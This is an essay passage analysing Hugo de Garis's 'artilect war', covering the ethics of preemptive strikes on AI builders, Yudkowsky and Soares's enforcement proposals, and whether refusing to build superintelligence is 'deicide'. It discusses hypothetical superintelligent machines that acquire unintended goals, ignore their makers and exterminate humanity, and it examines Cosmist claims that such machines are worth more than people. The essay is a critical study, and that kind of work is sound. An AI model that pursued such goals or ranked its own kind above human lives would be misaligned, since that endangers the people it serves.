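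But the burglar and the dictator are already killing people, while the Cosmists have killed nobody and don't want to. The Terrans fear a machine that the Cosmists haven't built yet and that might turn out to be harmless.

In a 2001 essay for Kurzweil's website, de Garis wrote that Terrans would try to exterminate Cosmists "in the limit", if the Cosmists insisted on building artilects. A legal ban would come first, enforced by spying and punishment. By 2008 he was arguing that the Terrans could no longer wait. His paper from that year says that artilects and advanced Cyborgs will easily defeat humans once they exist, so the Terrans have a limited "time window" in which to strike. He grants that artilects might leave the planet and ignore people, but he thinks Terran politicians would have to prepare for the worst by exterminating the Cosmists.

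The arithmetic seems to favour the Terrans if the purge kills relatively few people. In a world of 8 billion, a purge that killed 5 million would save more lives on average than it took if it lowered the probability of human extermination by more than 1 in 1,600. But in de Garis's forecast the Cosmists have weapons ready, and the purge sets off a war that kills billions. If 4 billion people died, the purge would have to lower the probability by more than 50 percentage points. That threshold would be lower, perhaps much lower, if the count included the future generations that extinction would prevent. Because the Terrans argue that nobody can calculate the risk, they can't say whether the purge would meet either threshold.

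### Self-defence before the attack

Even if an attack would save more lives than it took, that would not settle whether Terrans may kill these particular people. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer argues that a state may strike first if the other side clearly intends to injure it and is actively preparing to do so, and if waiting would greatly increase the danger. Walzer thinks Israel met these conditions in June 1967, when it attacked Egypt. He rejects preventive war, in which a state attacks a rival because the rival's growing power might make it dangerous one day.

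The Terrans can point to active preparation and argue that waiting is dangerous, but the Cosmists don't intend to injure anyone. The philosopher Jeff McMahan's *Killing in War* (2009) gives the Terrans some support. He argues that people become liable to attack, meaning that an attack would not wrong them, if they are morally responsible for a threat of wrongful harm, even if they don't intend the harm. In one of his examples, a careful driver loses control of a well-maintained car through bad luck, and the car heads for a pedestrian. McMahan thinks the pedestrian may kill the driver if nothing else will stop the car, because the driver chose to do something that carries a small, known risk of killing people. Someone who knowingly builds a machine that might exterminate humanity bears far more responsibility than that driver.

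But the car in the example is already heading for the pedestrian. It would be wrong to shoot careful drivers in their garages because one of them might lose control next year. A builder's liability also would not extend to everyone on the Cosmist side. McMahan thinks most civilians contribute too little to an unjust war for their enemies to be justified in killing them. He makes an exception for people like the executives of the United Fruit Company, who helped persuade the US government to overthrow Guatemala's government in 1954. By that reasoning, the head of an artilect project might be liable to attack if nothing else would stop the project. Millions of people who merely held Cosmist opinions would not be liable, and a Cyborg who had put an implant in their own head and threatened nobody would not be either.

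Because munitions workers make what soldiers need to fight, Walzer allows attacks on them in their factories, but not in their homes. He also discusses Vemork, a plant in occupied Norway that produced heavy water, which the Allies feared would help Germany build an atomic bomb. The planners sent in commandos, who faced great risk, because bombing the plant would have endangered more civilians. A Terran who followed this example would destroy the equipment and spare as many people as possible.

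Walzer makes one exception to the rule against killing the innocent, "supreme emergency". He thinks Britain could justify bombing German cities while a Nazi victory seemed close and Britain had no other way to hit back, but not once that danger had passed. Extinction would be worse than a Nazi victory, but the exception also requires that the danger be close and that there be nothing else left to try. A purge that began while arrests and sabotage were still possible would not qualify.

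The Terrans will answer that such caution assumes they would get another chance. An example from the theory of self-defence supports them. A kidnapper tells his captive that he will kill her in a week, and her only opportunity to kill him is today. The threat isn't imminent, but few people would tell her to wait. Imminence usually matters because it shows that milder measures have run out. If artilects could defeat humanity soon after someone switched them on, anyone who waited for proof that they were hostile would get it too late to act on it.

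This is a good reply to the requirement that a threat be imminent, but the captive knows what her kidnapper intends and that she has no other way out, while the Terrans know neither. People have also been wrong before in believing that they had to act before it was too late. Around 1950 the mathematician John von Neumann, a pioneer of computing, favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build up a nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union built the arsenal, but the war he expected never came. Attacking to prevent that war would have killed enormous numbers of people.

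De Garis's own forecast makes the first strike look even worse. If the Terrans win the war, he predicts, the dream of building artilects will survive, and another secret society will try again after a few decades. He imagines several such cycles, "until eventually the Cosmists win". If he is right, each purge would only delay the artilects. Planning a purge would also give the Cosmists a better claim to strike first than the Terrans have, because the Cosmists would be facing people who clearly intended to kill them, were preparing to do it, and would become more dangerous the longer the Cosmists waited.

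### Yudkowsky and Soares

The closest thing to a Terran manifesto today is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that developers can train a system to behave in certain ways but can't choose the goals it ends up with. Similarly, evolution favoured people who left descendants, but those descendants went on to invent contraception. They think a machine far more intelligent than humanity would pursue whatever goals it had acquired and use up what people need to live.

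De Garis's Terrans want to stop artilects from being built because nobody knows what the machines would do. Yudkowsky and Soares think the outcome is predictable even though the details aren't, much as a beginner playing a grandmaster can foresee who will win without foreseeing the moves. In their view, very few of the goals that training might produce would leave room for people. This claim is much bolder than the Terrans' and needs more evidence. A review in Lawfare calls it unproven. The Claude experiments suggest that developers have some influence over a model's values, but Kutasov and colleagues note that nobody yet knows whether their methods will keep working as models become more capable.

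To enforce a ban, Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to gather the specialised chips that AI needs into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. In the book, they suggest making it illegal to own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without monitoring. If a country built an unmonitored data centre and diplomacy failed, the treaty's members would destroy it with conventional weapons. Yudkowsky would apply this even to North Korea, which may have around 50 nuclear bombs. He doubts North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, but he doesn't think fear of one should stop the strike.

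They share the Terrans' willingness to risk war, but their targets are buildings and chips. Yudkowsky wants force that people can predict and avoid. A government can avoid the airstrike by not building the data centre, or by shutting it down after the warning, whereas a Cosmist can do little to avoid a purge. One reader objected beneath his essay that states can be capricious too, so a state's backing doesn't make violence predictable. De Garis's 2008 scenario supports the objection, because Terrans who had seized a world government would be using state power to kill people for their beliefs. The draft's legal limit, with known penalties for breaking it, is closer to what Yudkowsky wants, although he doesn't call for executions.

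Yudkowsky also argues that attacking individuals wouldn't work. If the head of an AI laboratory tried to shut it down, the owners would appoint someone else. If one company failed, others would buy the chips it would have used. Stopping 5 per cent of AI research would make everyone die slightly later, rather than save 5 per cent of humanity. He compares such attacks to parents killing puppies because their child has cancer. However certain they are of the diagnosis, killing puppies doesn't cure cancer.

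The writer Zvi Mowshowitz published *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He points out that the vast majority of prominent people who fear extinction from AI have for years condemned all violence except what the state needs to enforce the law.

The argument that attacks are futile depends on the AI industry being large and its people replaceable. It would be weaker for the small asteroid colony in de Garis's draft, where a single attack might end the project, at least for a generation. Yudkowsky would then have to rely on his distinction between lawful and unlawful force, and he would presumably want the colony treated like North Korea's data centre, with a warning first and a missile strike if the warning failed.

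Unlike the Terrans, Yudkowsky and Soares do not rule out superhuman machines forever. They object to building them with present methods and understanding, and suggest that humanity might first find ways to make people more intelligent, so that somebody could solve the problem properly. De Garis's Terrans would tolerate a little genetic improvement within the human range, but they would fear the results of going much further, as they fear Cyborgs.

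## Why de Garis takes both sides

For about ten years de Garis presented the Cosmist and Terran cases in public without choosing between them. His friends began to call him a hypocrite for expecting humanity to pick a side when he wouldn't. He thought they had a point, so he chose. In the 2001 draft, he declares himself a Cosmist "deep down" and writes that it would be a cosmic tragedy if humanity never built artilects. But he adds that he isn't wholly one, since a true Cosmist would build brains and keep quiet about the danger. He therefore describes himself as a Cosmist in private and a Terran in public.

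### Pride and horror

De Garis writes that on his deathbed he would be proud to be the "father of the artificial brain", but that the thought of history condemning him as the "father of gigadeath" horrifies him. He had lived with the effects of mass murder through his second wife, whose mother the Nazis gassed at Auschwitz. When his wife was five, somebody handed her to a stranger on the station platform in Brussels where the cattle trucks were waiting. De Garis calls Hitler, Stalin and Mao monsters, and asks whether he will be a worse one.

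De Garis lies awake at night in awe of what artilects could do, then wakes hours later in a sweat from a recurring nightmare in which they kill his descendants as vermin. In the first chapter he says he is a Cosmist in his heart, but by the fourth he says his head is Cosmist and his heart is horrified. The second description fits the rest of his writing better, because he also says that the more he thinks about artilects, the more of a Cosmist he becomes.

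It would be more accurate to call de Garis a Cosmist who thinks the public has a right to refuse artilects. "Terran in public" is misleading because Terrans want a ban on artilects, while de Garis publicly asks only that people hear about the danger early enough to stop the Cosmists if they want to, and he hopes they won't want to. He writes that his "true goal" is to see humanity, or part of it, build artilects successfully. His Cosmism isn't very private either, since he announces it in the first chapter of a book he put online.

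De Garis has used different labels in public. An old copy of Wikipedia's *Hugo de Garis* lists a news item about an event in Zurich in March 2000 that billed him as the Cosmist and the British cybernetics professor Kevin Warwick as the Terran. In the 2008 paper, de Garis calls himself "highly ambivalent". When he wrote *The Coming Artilect War* (de Garis, 2012), a reposted essay from his years at Xiamen, he was still a Cosmist in private but had "mixed feelings" in public. He could also argue one side when an occasion required it, and IEET's *Debate on AGI* (2009) records him arguing that godlike machines would be catastrophic, against J. Storrs Hall of the Foresight Institute, who expected utopia.

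His underlying view seems to have changed little. When Bruno Bayley interviewed him for *Vice* and asked whether he was making an artificial brain himself, de Garis said yes and restated both halves of the dilemma. He said it would be tragic for humanity to freeze its development at its present "puny" level. In June 2026, he discussed the question with the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. The Lifeboat Foundation's summary of the interview, *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?*, describes him as still torn. He treats current AI systems almost as intellectual companions, but doubts that people can guarantee lasting control over machines that improve themselves.

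### Why he didn't stop

People often asked de Garis why he kept building brains if he was so worried. His main practical reason in the draft is that useful AI was close, while dangerous AI was still far away. He thought that over the next 30 to 40 years robots would take over boring, dirty and dangerous jobs, giving people more time for things they enjoyed. Matching human intelligence would take much longer. He therefore thought it would be premature to stop in 2001, but that humanity should start thinking at once so it would be ready to decide when machines threatened to overtake it.

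This was reasonable to say about his own project, because his short-term goal posed no danger to the public. According to *Hugo de Garis*, a profile on Ben Goertzel's website, that goal was a robot kitten called Robokoneko. He also thought brain builders had a duty to warn the public because they would be the first to see what was coming.

But he also wanted to speed the research up. In 2001 he was dreaming of national brain-building projects costing billions of dollars. At Xiamen he hoped to persuade the Chinese government to set up an agency like NASA, with thousands of scientists and engineers, and he suggested that the United States do the same. By his own account of economic and military momentum, research on that scale would become very hard to stop. This weakens his defence considerably, because if every year of progress makes stopping harder, people who wait until the danger is close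 may no longer have the choice he wanted to give them.

He also says that research would continue without him. The philosopher Bernard Williams examined this kind of reasoning in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). In his example, George, an unemployed chemist who hates chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take it. Williams disagrees that George should obviously accept, because that view treats George's own actions as no more his concern than the other chemist's. Even someone who thinks George should accept would have trouble excusing de Garis on the same grounds, because George would be slowing the work down and de Garis was trying to speed it up.

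De Garis did warn people, which a more single-minded replacement might not have done. But he could have warned them after leaving the field, as Jacob Coxon did after resigning from Anthropic.

One reader suggested that horror stories might lead to a ban on de Garis's research. De Garis called this good advice and said that he would "tone down a bit - perhaps" if public opinion became too negative. This reply further weakens his defence, because he can't both warn people so that they are free to stop the work and soften the warning when they look likely to stop it.

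The other reply concerns the question he says tortures him most, whether he would continue if he were certain that billions of people would die as a result. He answers that his "cold Cosmist side" would push ahead, that his human side finds the idea repulsive, and that he will have to learn to live with the dilemma, but he never says he would stop. The argument that the danger is decades away should reassure people only if the person making it would stop once those decades had passed.

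### The timetable, 25 years on

De Garis's predicted dates were not entirely consistent. In one part of the 2001 draft, he expects artificial brains to be a trillion-dollar-a-year industry within 20 years. In another, he thinks it will take at least 50 years "to even begin to make real achievements" in building them, and he doubts they will reach human intelligence by then. In the Goertzel profile, he says that real AI must wait until scientists can scan the brain, probably in a decade or two. In his later essay, he predicted that nearly everyone would own a home robot in about ten years. Danaylov reports that in 2012 de Garis also thought a Hollywood film would help make species dominance a mainstream issue by 2014.

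At the end of 2026, AI systems running in data centres have solved famous open problems in mathematics. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. They still do some ordinary work badly, most homes have no robot more advanced than a vacuum cleaner, and nobody has copied the design of the human brain. But AI has come much further in 25 years than de Garis expected in 50, without the brain scans he thought it would need.

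One reader warned de Garis that machines might develop too fast for people to organise into camps at all, a criticism he said made him think more than any other. He replied that the outcome depended on the "climbing time", the gap between the first signs of real intelligence in machines and their explosive growth, which he expected to last decades. He thought the public and governments would need only five to ten years to react, but if the climb took just a few years, there would be no debate and no artilect war. Five to ten years from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is late 2027 to late 2032. Nobody knows whether explosive growth will come by then, or at all, but it is no longer safe to assume that people have decades to decide.

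De Garis said that humanity should be ready to choose once artificial brains "really do start becoming smart" and threaten to become much smarter quickly. That describes 2026 far better than 2001. He had retired long before then, so he never had to decide whether to stop on these grounds, but anyone who builds advanced AI today and uses his defence does. A builder who accepted his reasoning would now have to support a public decision on whether to go on, and be willing to stop if the answer was no. The physicist Joseph Rotblat did something similar in 1944. He had joined the atomic bomb project because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and he left when he learned that Germany had given up.

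De Garis didn't name any particular ability that would show the time had come. Without one, a builder can keep saying the time hasn't come until it is too late.

### What the audience votes show

De Garis ended his talks by asking the audience to vote. According to his 2008 paper, he asked whether they personally felt that humanity should build artilects, even though highly advanced ones might decide to wipe humanity out. He had expected about 10 per cent to side with the Cosmists, because he thought most people would put their families before a distant and abstract goal, but the share was usually between 40 and 60 per cent.

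He first suspected that people were voting almost at random because the ideas were new to them. To test this, he changed his talks, describing gigadeath more vividly and giving more of the Terran arguments. The vote stayed near the middle. He gradually decided that the question divides people within themselves. Listeners told him that they felt as torn as he did, and only a minority were clearly in one camp. (A few told him that he deserved to be killed if he persisted, and he congratulated them on being among the first Terrans.)

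But his test couldn't rule out random voting. If people were choosing more or less at random, a gloomier talk would have made no difference, which is what he found. The range of results doesn't rule it out either, because if 100 people each tossed a coin, the number of heads would fall between 40 and 60 about 96% of the time. He could have learned more by letting people answer "undecided", or by asking the same people again a week later to see how many answered the same way.

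He doesn't report how many people voted, or how many talks he counted. His listeners had chosen to attend a lecture on godlike machines, so they were probably more interested in them than most people. Opinion polls of the general public have since found much less enthusiasm for superhuman AI. The listeners had also just heard a single speaker, who wanted artilects himself, explain the two sides. The question gave no probability of extermination, so people who voted yes may have been imagining a much smaller risk than those who voted no, such as one in a million rather than one in two.

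De Garis thinks that such an even split will make the war more bitter. But half an audience voting yes could mean that half are committed Cosmists, or that nearly everyone is undecided and leans slightly one way. The second seems more likely if he is right that most people feel both ways. Undecided people seem less likely to start killing each other, though events might harden their opinions.

### Is it incoherent to be torn?

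De Garis can favour building artilects and still be horrified by the deaths it might cause, although it would be incoherent to believe both that humanity should build them and that it shouldn't. In *Ethical Consistency* (1965), Williams argues that moral conflicts are often more like conflicts between desires than conflicts between beliefs. Discovering that two of your beliefs contradict each other gives you a reason to give one up, but when you can carry out only one of two duties, the other doesn't turn out to have been a mistake, and you may go on regretting that you failed in it.

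Williams mentions Agamemnon, the Greek king who sacrificed his daughter so that his fleet could sail to Troy. Someone in that position might be in agony afterwards and still believe he had made the best choice he could. Similarly, a Cosmist who thought the gamble justified would be a worse person if he felt calm about the prospect of billions of deaths. De Garis's nightmares are therefore not evidence that his thinking is muddled, but they don't justify his choice either.

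De Garis may also be unsure which side is right. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord discuss how people should act when they don't know which moral view is true. Where the views can be put on a common scale, they recommend scoring each option on every view, multiplying each score by your confidence in that view, and adding up the results. They object to simply following the view you think most likely to be true, because that ignores how much is at stake on each view.

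It could be rational to be a Cosmist deep down and a Terran in public. Suppose someone is 60 per cent confident in the Cosmist view and 40 per cent confident in the Terran one. Not building artilects scores 0 on both views. Building them scores +10 on the Cosmist view and −100 on the Terran view, with the risk of extermination already included. Weighted by confidence, building them scores 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 100 = −34, so this person should oppose it despite leaning towards Cosmism.

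But the result depends on the scores. If building scored +1,000 on the Cosmist view, the total would be +560, and a Cosmist who thinks one artilect is worth a trillion trillion people would score it far higher. Scores that large raise another problem, because huge stakes can outweigh small probabilities. It is also unclear how to compare a Cosmist's points with a Terran's. For views that share no common scale, MacAskill and his co-authors suggest adjusting the scores so that each view's are equally spread out. When there are only two options, this means following the view you find more likely, so de Garis would build.

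He could do better by waiting. A delay of a century should hardly matter to someone who thinks in billions of years, and later generations could still choose to build artilects, whereas nobody could reconsider after artilects had exterminated humanity. A Cosmist might worry that a pause would become a permanent ban, or that humanity would destroy itself in some other way first. Those are real risks, but someone as torn as de Garis should probably accept them. His advice in 2001 to debate the question before artilects were imminent is consistent with waiting, but his plans for a Chinese NASA of brain builders are not.

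## Is refusing to create a god a form of killing?

De Garis calls the refusal to build artilects "a kind of 'deicide'", and "deicide" makes people think of a victim. Someone who uses the word about artilects could be making any of three claims:

1. Deciding not to build an artilect kills it.
2. Deciding not to build an artilect kills and wrongs nobody, but the universe loses something of great value.
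3. Switching off an artilect that already exists kills it.

Only switching off an existing artilect would be killing in the ordinary sense. De Garis's arguments are nearly all about lost value, but the word he chose suggests killing.

### Killing needs a victim

Jeff McMahan explains in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?* (2024) that death is bad for someone mainly because it prevents them from having good things they would otherwise have had. He thinks its badness also depends on how closely memory, character and desires connect the victim to the later self who would have enjoyed those things. An artilect that nobody builds has no memories, desires or later self, so refusing to build it can't be bad for it. Similarly, a couple who decide not to have a child haven't killed one or let one die, however happy the child would have been.

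De Garis also stretches the idea of killing elsewhere in the 2001 draft. He imagines a young mother who adds a speck of advanced circuitry to her newborn's brain, so that only about a trillionth of its mental capacity goes on human thoughts. He writes that she has in effect "killed" her baby, again using quotation marks. This is also an exaggeration, but the baby did exist beforehand, unlike a god that was never built.

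### Switching off a machine that already exists

In the draft, De Garis imagines scientists scanning a human brain in full detail and running the copy on a computer. He asks whether switching the computer off would be murder. If the scientists decided that such copies were not people, they could duplicate them and experiment on them as they liked, which he compares to vivisection. Later, a reader suggests putting an artilect in front of a mirror and destroying it if it recognises itself. De Garis replies that the reader obviously doesn't recognise "silicon rights", and that many Cosmists would consider this murder.

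If the artilect were conscious and wanted to go on living, the Cosmists would have a good case, because it shouldn't matter what a mind is made of. The mirror test would be a poor way to tell whether it was conscious, though. A simple program could match a camera image to a stored picture of its own casing, while dogs usually fail to recognise themselves in mirrors but certainly feel pain. Switching a machine off would be more like anaesthetising an animal than killing it, because someone might switch the machine on again with its memory intact. Erasing the only copy would be more like killing it. Even that would not always be murder, since people could destroy an artilect that was about to exterminate them, just as they could kill a human attacker.

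The Terrans might therefore commit deicide in a fairly literal sense, for example by firing missiles at an asteroid where artilects were already running. But this gives them a reason to stop the Cosmists before any artilect exists, a policy de Garis also calls deicide even though it would prevent the need to kill a god.

The Cosmists, on the other hand, might cause many artilects to be killed. In his 1990 article, de Garis expects artilects to improve themselves by experimenting on their offspring, and asks whether the offspring would accept being "terminated" when their parents judged an experiment a failure. If the parents spared them, every experiment would add another immortal being that used up scarce resources. He suggests that artilects might limit the number of experiments, replace old artilects with new ones, or migrate into space.

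Human builders who used de Garis's own method would face the same problem. Evolving his stick-legged walkers meant discarding tens of thousands of failed circuits. Nobody needs to mourn circuits that only moved stick legs, but if someone evolved an artilect this way, the last few thousand failures might be conscious and far more intelligent than people. A Terran who never started the experiment would not have to delete any of them.

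### The visitor and the bacteria

To explain his sense of loss, de Garis asks the reader of the draft to imagine being an extraterrestrial with godlike technology who visits Earth 3 billion years ago, when all life is still single-celled. The visitor alters the DNA of every bacterium so that none can evolve into many-celled creatures. There will never be plants, animals or people, and so no Einstein and no Beethoven's Ninth Symphony. De Garis asks whether that is a tragedy. He admits that the rise of larger creatures "was no picnic for the bacteria", since the larger creatures ate them in vast numbers. Artilects might wipe out billions of people, he continues, but they might also produce their own equivalent of Beethoven's Ninth, which people could no more appreciate than a mouse could study general relativity.

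Most people would probably agree that the visitor had done something dreadful. The story is good evidence that preventing great things can be a tragedy even if nobody is left to notice. But the visitor doesn't kill anyone. The bacteria go on dividing, and Beethoven can't die because he never lives. So even if the story persuades people that refusing to build artilects would be tragic, it gives de Garis no reason to call the refusal deicide.

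Some of the story's power comes from hindsight, because readers already know the symphony and owe their existence to complex life. De Garis could also have mentioned Auschwitz, or the hundreds of millions of years in which animals have eaten one another alive. Most people would still be glad that complex life evolved, but they would be weighing good against bad, and nobody can yet say what good or bad artilects would bring.

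The story also doesn't show that the bacteria had a duty to die so that greater beings could evolve. Bacteria almost certainly feel nothing, so being eaten isn't bad for them, whereas people have plans and children and don't want to die. For a closer comparison, suppose the visitor finds a planet of peaceful people and learns that something greater will evolve there only if predators hunt them to extinction. A visitor who protected these people would hardly be a monster. Besides, the bacteria were never in danger of dying out. They still vastly outnumber all the animals on Earth, and tens of trillions of them live in each human body.

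The visitor also interferes from outside with something that would otherwise happen by itself, while artilects will exist only if people make them. Someone who secretly sterilised a town would do its inhabitants a terrible wrong. If the inhabitants all decided to have no more children, the town would be just as empty a century later, but nobody would have wronged them.

Humanity is unlikely to be unanimous, as a Cosmist could point out, and Terran police who close a laboratory are interfering with people who want to build. Those people might have a legitimate complaint about their own freedom to do research, but they couldn't complain on behalf of an artilect that didn't exist. That freedom, like others, would be limited by the danger to everyone else.

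### Happy people and miserable people

Philosophers have discussed duties to merely possible beings mostly in connection with having children. Utilitarianism, the theory that people should bring about as much happiness as possible, seems to imply that they should have a child whenever this would add to the total. Jan Narveson denied this in *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967), arguing that utilitarianism commits us to making people happy, but not to creating more people because they would be happy.

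Many people also think that misery counts differently from happiness when we decide whether to create someone. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer imagines a button that would create a man called Zeke without making anyone else better or worse off. Zeke would suffer for sixty years and never be happy. Pressing the button would clearly be wrong. If another button would create someone who would have sixty happy years, pressing it would be fine, but few people would think you had done anything wrong if you didn't.

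Frick (2014) sets out this pair of judgements in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*. If a future person's life would foreseeably not be worth living, that alone is a strong moral reason not to create them. But there is no moral reason to create someone *just because* their life would be worth living, though there may be other reasons, such as the parents' wish for a child. Philosophers call this the procreation asymmetry, a label from a 1981 article by McMahan.

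The asymmetry can also apply to beings that aren't human. *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry*, for example, uses "person" to mean any individual with significant moral status. If artilects would have moral status and the asymmetry is correct, people have no duty to create a blissful artilect for its own sake, but they do have a strong reason not to create a miserable one.

An artilect could well be miserable. When a reader proposed putting a bomb inside every intelligent machine, de Garis replied that a machine of near-human intelligence would know about the bomb, and compared this to living under a guillotine. An immortal artilect could also suffer for far longer than any person. The asymmetry therefore gives the Terrans a reason not to build artilects even if they posed no danger to humanity, because the artilects themselves might suffer.

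### Why the asymmetry is hard to explain

Derek Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the obvious explanation runs into a difficulty, which he called the Non-Identity Problem. The explanation is that Zeke would exist and could complain about his life, while a happy person whom nobody creates can't complain.

McMahan gives the example of a woman with a condition that would leave any child she conceived with almost no sense of smell, so the child would enjoy food less than other people do. She could cure the condition by taking medicine for six weeks before conceiving, but she and her partner are impatient and conceive at once. Most people think she should have taken the medicine. Yet their child can't complain that she didn't, because if the couple had waited, they would have had a different child. So there can be a moral reason against doing something even if it makes nobody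 worse off than they would otherwise have been. The Terrans therefore can't prove that refusing to build artilects is innocent just by pointing out that it has no victim.

Frick tries to account for both the asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem. He thinks philosophers are wrong to treat well-being as something to promote, so that more of it is always a reason for action. On his view, our reasons to give people good lives are conditional on their existence. He compares creating people to making promises. If you make a promise, you have a reason to keep it, but you have no reason to make promises just so that you can keep them. Similarly, if you create someone, you should make sure their life goes well. You can meet this standard by creating a happy person or by creating nobody, and you fail only if you create a miserable person. If you are going to create somebody, you should also prefer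 the person whose life would go better, which is why the woman should take the medicine.

The comparison with promising suits de Garis's dilemma well because nobody can break a promise they never made, and humanity has made no promise to artilects. But philosophers still disagree about whether Frick's account works. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, consider it more plausible than earlier accounts but still find fault with it. *Against Conditional Beneficence* argues that Frick confuses two distinctions between kinds of reason. *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem* (Aaron, 2023) offers another account.

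### The case for creating good lives

McMahan himself now rejects the full asymmetry. He argues that there is a moral reason to create people who would be well off, though it is weaker than the reason not to create people who would be equally badly off. Zeke's future suffering counts against creating him, although he doesn't yet exist and can't want to avoid it, so McMahan asks why future happiness shouldn't count at least a little in favor of creating someone. He also points out that people accept suffering in their own lives, such as a debilitating operation, for greater goods later. If good things can outweigh bad ones within a life, it would be odd if they counted for nothing in deciding whether to create one.

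This is a strong argument, and many people who have never studied philosophy would agree that a world with more happy people is, other things being equal, somewhat better. But the results get stranger as happy lives are given more weight. Frick cites the philosopher John Broome's example of road safety. When a safer road saves someone's life, their descendants' total well-being is usually far greater than their own. If those descendants counted in full, governments would have to value road safety quite differently. In practice governments ignore them, and hardly anyone objects. Broome spent almost fifteen years arguing against the asymmetry, but he admitted he still found it intuitively appealing.

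Parfit gave a more extreme example, which he called the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose 10 billion people have excellent lives, each worth 100 units of well-being, for a total of 1 trillion. A world of 2 trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at 1 unit each, has a total of 2 trillion. Anyone who thinks only the total matters has to prefer the second world, and Parfit found this very hard to accept.

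"Deicide" is close to the right word only for people who judge everything by total happiness. To them, painlessly killing a happy person and failing to create an equally happy one are much the same, because the world loses the same amount of happiness either way. They think killing is usually worse only because of side effects such as grief and fear. If they are right, refusing to build a blissful artilect is about as bad as destroying one. But their view also implies that, side effects aside, a couple who stop at two children when they could have had a happy third do something about as bad as killing a child, which almost nobody believes.

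A Cosmist would do better to accept McMahan's weaker claim, which avoids this result. It would give people some reason to build artilects whose lives would go well, but it wouldn't make building them a duty, let alone entitle anyone to endanger other people.

Even a supporter of the asymmetry might accept that there is a reason to create artilects. Frick mentions in a note that the asymmetry could apply only to lives within a "neutral range", which has an upper limit. There would then be a reason to create someone whose life was above the limit, but not to create an ordinary happy person. Frick mainly defends the version without a limit, and nobody has said where the limit should be. But if there is one, a conscious artilect whose life was as good as de Garis imagines would presumably be above it.

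The asymmetry also concerns only the value of a life to the person who lives it, not the value of symphonies or scientific discoveries. Someone could deny that there was any reason to create Beethoven for his own sake and still think that his music gave the world a reason to be glad he existed. The story about the bacteria is probably best understood this way, because in it de Garis regrets the loss of great people and great works, not the loss of ordinary pleasures for billions.

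### The claim that survives

The Cosmist can still make a serious claim without accusing anyone of killing. If humanity never builds artilects, the universe may never contain minds, discoveries and works of art far greater than any that people can produce. That could be an immense loss, even though nobody would suffer it, and people who knowingly chose it would bear some responsibility. De Garis goes further in his 2001 essay, writing that the extinction of the human species would be a less significant tragedy than "not seeing the birth of the artilects".

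Parfit ended *Reasons and Persons* with a similar thought about humanity, comparing peace, a nuclear war that killed 99 per cent of the world's population, and one that killed everybody. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he believed most people would say the opposite. His reason was that Earth would remain habitable for at least another billion years and civilization might have only just begun. Anyone who mourns those lost years with good reason could also mourn artilects that nobody ever built.

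But this argument also counts against the Cosmists. If artilects exterminated humanity, they would destroy everything that people might have achieved in the next billion years and kill billions of people who wanted to live. The best objection to the Cosmist's claim is that these people would be victims, each entitled not to be killed, whereas unbuilt artilects are not entitled to anything. It may be good to create something wonderful, such as a concert hall, but people generally may not kill someone to do it, even if they are surgeons who could pay for the hall by killing a patient.

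People may also owe something to what already exists. In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), the political philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that there is a reason to preserve valuable things even when somewhat better ones could replace them. Someone who loves an old building wants that building to survive, not just for there to be as much architectural beauty as possible. Frick similarly argues that a supporter of the asymmetry can still care about humanity's long-term survival, because humanity is valuable for its own sake. A Cosmist could claim the same kind of value for artilects, but only once they existed.

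A Cosmist might reply that high enough stakes can outweigh claims and existing values. Whether they would here depends on how much an artilect would be worth and on whether humanity would be refusing forever or only for now, since a delay would lose much less.

A further difficulty is that artilects might themselves be able to create superior beings. In the draft, de Garis suggests that they might learn to build "femtolects", machines that would use the particles inside atomic nuclei as components. A femtolect could process a trillion trillion times as much information as an artilect of the same volume. He expects artilects to quarrel over whether to risk building femtolects, just as people would over building artilects. If refusing to create a superior being is always a greater tragedy than the extinction of the beings who refuse, the artilects would have to build femtolects, which would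 then have to build something even better if they could. No generation would ever be entitled to stop and enjoy what it had. A Cosmist could reply that artilects would be good enough to be allowed to stop, but would then have to explain why people aren't.

### Does an artilect deserve the name of god?

De Garis's accusation of deicide seems so grave partly because people usually speak of gods with reverence. If he had instead accused the Terrans of declining to build a very intelligent machine that might kill everyone, their refusal would sound like common sense.

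The accusation of deicide is also dangerous. For centuries, many Christians accused the Jews of deicide for the death of Jesus and used this to justify persecuting them. The Catholic Church formally rejected the idea of collective Jewish guilt only in 1965. Cosmists who came to see their opponents as "deicidal monsters" would find it easier to kill them. De Garis predicts this kind of hatred and also supplies some of the language for it.

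De Garis's definition of a god is fairly thin. The American Culture's *When men fabricate new gods, will those gods invent new universes?* quotes his 2011 essay, which defines a deity as "a massively intelligent entity capable of creating a universe". The article adds that home-made gods would probably develop minds of their own and ignore their creators' wishes. De Garis could answer that goodness has never been essential to being a god, since the ancient Greeks worshipped gods who were jealous, deceitful and cruel. But they made sacrifices to Poseidon largely because they believed he already existed and could sink their ships, and they would have been foolish to build such a god themselves.

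An artilect wouldn't have to be good to have moral status. If it could suffer, it would have a claim not to be tortured even if it was dangerous, just as a human murderer does. De Garis was right to ask philosophers for an "artilect ethics" to address such rights. Reverence goes beyond awe and respect for rights, because it involves being willing to defer to something and perhaps make sacrifices for it. An artilect would have to earn reverence by being good, and nobody can know before it is built that it would be good.

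An artilect that cared about people would presumably not have wanted its makers to risk billions of lives to create it, and it would understand why others had refused. If it instead held the refusal against them and thought its own life justified their deaths, it would not deserve their reverence.

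## Could one artilect be worth more than trillions of people?

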